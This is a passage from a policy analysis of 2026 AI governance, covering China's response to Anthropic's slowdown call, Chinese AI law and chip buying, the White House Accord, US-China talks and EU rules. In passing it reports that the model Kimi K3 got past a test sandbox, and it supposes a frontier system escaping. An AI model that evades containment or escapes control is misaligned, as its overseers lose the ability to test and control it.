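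The Chinese government responded to Amodei's warning within two days. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called it fearmongering. The ministry's spokesman said that stoking fear, confrontation and ruthless competition would harm global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. The state-backed newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

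The reaction to Amodei's proposal was a poor test of how China would respond to a leader that simply slowed down. Amodei had asked everyone to slow down, but he had also asked the American government to weaken China's position through chip controls, and much of the Chinese criticism was about the second request. Chinese critics might have responded more warmly to a proposal without the controls, or they might have found another reason to object.

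A company that plans to slow down and use its lead to work on safety has good reason to restrict its followers' chips, which is one way to keep them from catching up in the meantime. Unfortunately, such measures also make followers more likely to see the slowdown as hostile.

A later Chinese complaint is more useful to a leading developer that wants to be believed. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to protect their market dominance. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar accusation. Both outlets are partisan, but the Chinese government has little besides this kind of conduct by which to judge an American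 company. A pause that required the company to give something up and that outsiders could check would be harder to dismiss than an essay.

### Laws, standards and money in China

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the agency also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. China doesn't yet have a single national AI law.

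The announcement was probably not a response to anything an American company had done. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, China's justice minister promised at the annual parliamentary session to speed up research into AI legislation. A foreign ministry official said something similar at the United Nations in August, and the planning agency made its November announcement at one of a series of press conferences on the new five-year plan. By then, officials were talking about speeding up the legislation itself and not just the research, but an ordinary legislative process would also have moved from research to legislation.

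The law could still matter a great deal to a leading American company, because it would bind Chinese followers that American law can't easily reach. Life-cycle standards could apply during training, before a company publishes a model's weights, but the November announcement gave too few details to tell whether they will.

Chinese public money mostly pushes in the other direction. In October, 财新网 headlines reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a batch of projects, and that 800 billion yuan of policy financing had gone to AI, the digital economy and other areas. Private AI investment is about 23 times as large in the United States as in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Fudan University. That comparison excludes most Chinese state spending, so the real gap is probably smaller.

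### Racing to superintelligence or spreading AI widely

The purpose of this money matters to a leading developer. If the Chinese government wants to build superintelligence first, it will probably use any American pause to get ahead. If it mainly wants factories, hospitals and cities to use AI, it may be content to follow a few months behind, and a pause at the frontier would change its plans much less.

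The best evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". *Qiushi*'s warning is also consistent with racing, because a government that fears an intelligence explosion may want to control one. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond it, though this could change quickly.

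Other evidence suggests that the state wants AI to be widely used. An industry ministry official said in August that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards and companies were using AI at every stage from research to maintenance (闫 (2026), in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Chinese officials have also led work on international standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 49 standards for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 for general matters, such as data governance and security. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes China's strategy at the frontier as "fast following".

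China's chip purchases may be more revealing than its standards. In May, the United States reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, about 750,000 in total. Nvidia hadn't delivered any when Fudan University published its analysis later that month. In November, Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

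A government that wanted to be first to build superintelligence, and expected somebody to build it within two years, would surely have urged its companies to buy as many of these chips as possible. Fudan University gives several reasons for China's hesitation. The American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which raises fears of tampering. China also wants to develop its own chip industry. These reasons are good if the competition will last ten years, but much weaker if it will last only two.

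So the Chinese government seems to be preparing for a long competition more than trying to win quickly. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a secret project wouldn't show up in Nvidia's orders and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The strategy could also change, because chips bought to run factory software can train models too. A leading developer that relies on China's relaxed timetable would probably get less warning of a change than it wanted.

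### Chinese companies and the state

Official support for open-weight models fits China's strategy of putting AI to wide use. Free models help Chinese businesses adopt AI and encourage developers abroad to build on Chinese technology. 钟言 urges countries to encourage open source, and the *Qiushi* essay says that mistrust between great powers hinders cooperation on open source. Chinese officials also know that openness has drawbacks. 青原 mentions criminals who mass-produce fake content with open-source tools, and flaws in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. The essay recommends better rules for reporting such flaws and doesn't ask companies to keep their weights private.

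Companies have made different choices within this policy. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese company publicly gave that reason for delaying open weights. Baptista and Chen note that the company's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about Project Glasswing. Z.ai also limited its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users and promised to audit selected open-source software. This is the best example of anyone in China following a leading company's caution, and nothing suggests that the government ordered it. But Z.ai is also interested in a self-training model, which shows that a company can copy Anthropic's caution about release and still race to improve its models.

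If Wagner is right that Z.ai was the first to present safety as a reason for delay, Moonshot did not do so when it published Kimi K3 the month before. In August, K3 got past a sandbox Britain's AI Security Institute was using to test it. DeepSeek has adapted its models to Huawei's chips, which helps the Chinese state reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

Alibaba publishes many open-weight models but has withheld the weights of some of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. It sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to charge for its best model. If more Chinese companies withheld their best weights, fewer people could misuse the newest Chinese models, but outsiders would find it harder to tell how far behind the companies were. A leading developer deciding how long to pause would lose some of its best evidence about the size of its lead.

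### The White House Accord

The American government's main safety measure of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

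Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before it is settled what they should check.

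The accord covers the three companies that were closest to the frontier in October, so the leader and its nearest rivals have made the same promises. It leaves out every Chinese developer and Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. None of the promises limits how fast a signatory can improve its models.

The companies' warnings may have helped bring about the safety accord. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, but signed the accord about two weeks later. The Hugging Face break-in had also made AI safety harder to ignore, and the midterm elections were approaching. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a less likely cause, because the White House had already arranged the meeting by then.

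### China as an argument against American limits

Trump still opposes stronger rules, partly because of China. When he and Xi agreed in September on an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

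Officials have used America's lead over China to support quite different policies. In May, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". In June, according to Axios, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months. By July, Kimi K3 had made the lead look even shorter. Chow reported that Washington was asking three questions, none of them about slowing down: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI.

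No lead would ever justify limits if a long one made them unnecessary and a short one made them too risky. A more careful, and correct, version of the argument is that limits create a disadvantage when they bind only American companies. The size of that disadvantage depends on the limit. A rule that slowed the training of new models might shorten the lead, whereas better security for model weights would protect it.

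The administration also wants American companies to publish open-weight models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) left the choice to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards. This makes sense as a way to compete with China for users abroad, but it does nothing to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

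### What the US–China talks produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The United States and China had held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration did not schedule a second round in 2025. The first 2026 meeting, in Beijing, revived the idea of a second round, and the next two meetings produced more specific results.

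In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but noted that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Bessent later said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

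*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts about incidents that threatened national security. The OpenAI break-in might not have qualified, because its main victim was a private company. The White House also didn't say whether companies would have to tell their governments about incidents. Without such a requirement, a government might not learn of an incident and so couldn't report it over the hotline.

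In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered major military operations, which is a much narrower promise. China's account of the meeting was short and added little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without specifying them.

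EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described the United States, which was in the lead, rejecting common rules while China, which was behind, asked for coordination. The White House's Michael Kratsios welcomed dialogue but said that it mustn't "drift toward global governance". China's requests don't show that it would slow down alone, because an enforced tie would favour the follower, as it does in *AI 2040*.

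The talks could still help the leading developer. If one of its systems escaped, a working channel would let the American government explain that the escape wasn't a deliberate attack. That would reduce the danger of a war or a panicked race, though it wouldn't give the company more time for safety work.

### Britain, Europe and the middle powers

Britain wants an agreement that would include more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Leading companies had also warned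 of this, but that doesn't show that any particular company's disclosure changed British policy.

The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover both the leader and its main followers. Xi has already endorsed human control in almost the same words as Burnham. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, especially because the American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British companies may wait some time for binding rules.

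Among the measures discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act already comes close to binding both leaders and followers by law:

| Measure | Legal force | Leading American companies | Chinese followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Not covered |
| China's comprehensive AI law | Still in preparation | Probably little effect outside China | Likely to be covered |
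| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | No known duty to report | No known duty to report |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Depends on the US government | Depends on the Chinese government |
| EU AI Act | Law | Covered if they offer models in the EU | Covered if they offer models in the EU |

Even the EU law has a gap that favours followers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and so requires extra safety work, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was below that threshold. The European Commission can designate other models, but it has to notice them first. A follower that reproduces a leader's dangerous capability with less compute a few months later may therefore avoid the strictest rules, even if the leader is subject to them.

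Many other countries depend on models they didn't build. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models. *Qiushi*'s website calls for offering developing countries computing power and training. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built a version of its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc in September. Switzerland's public universities have instead developed their own open model, Apertus, though it is far from the frontier.

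For these countries, an American company that withholds a model is also a supplier that might cut them off. They can already turn to Chinese open-weight models, so a cautious leader may lose users abroad and give Chinese companies more influence. An agreement to stop publishing frontier weights would have to offer these countries something in return, such as reliable access to models in monitored data centers. Otherwise, they would have good reason to help the next publisher ignore it.
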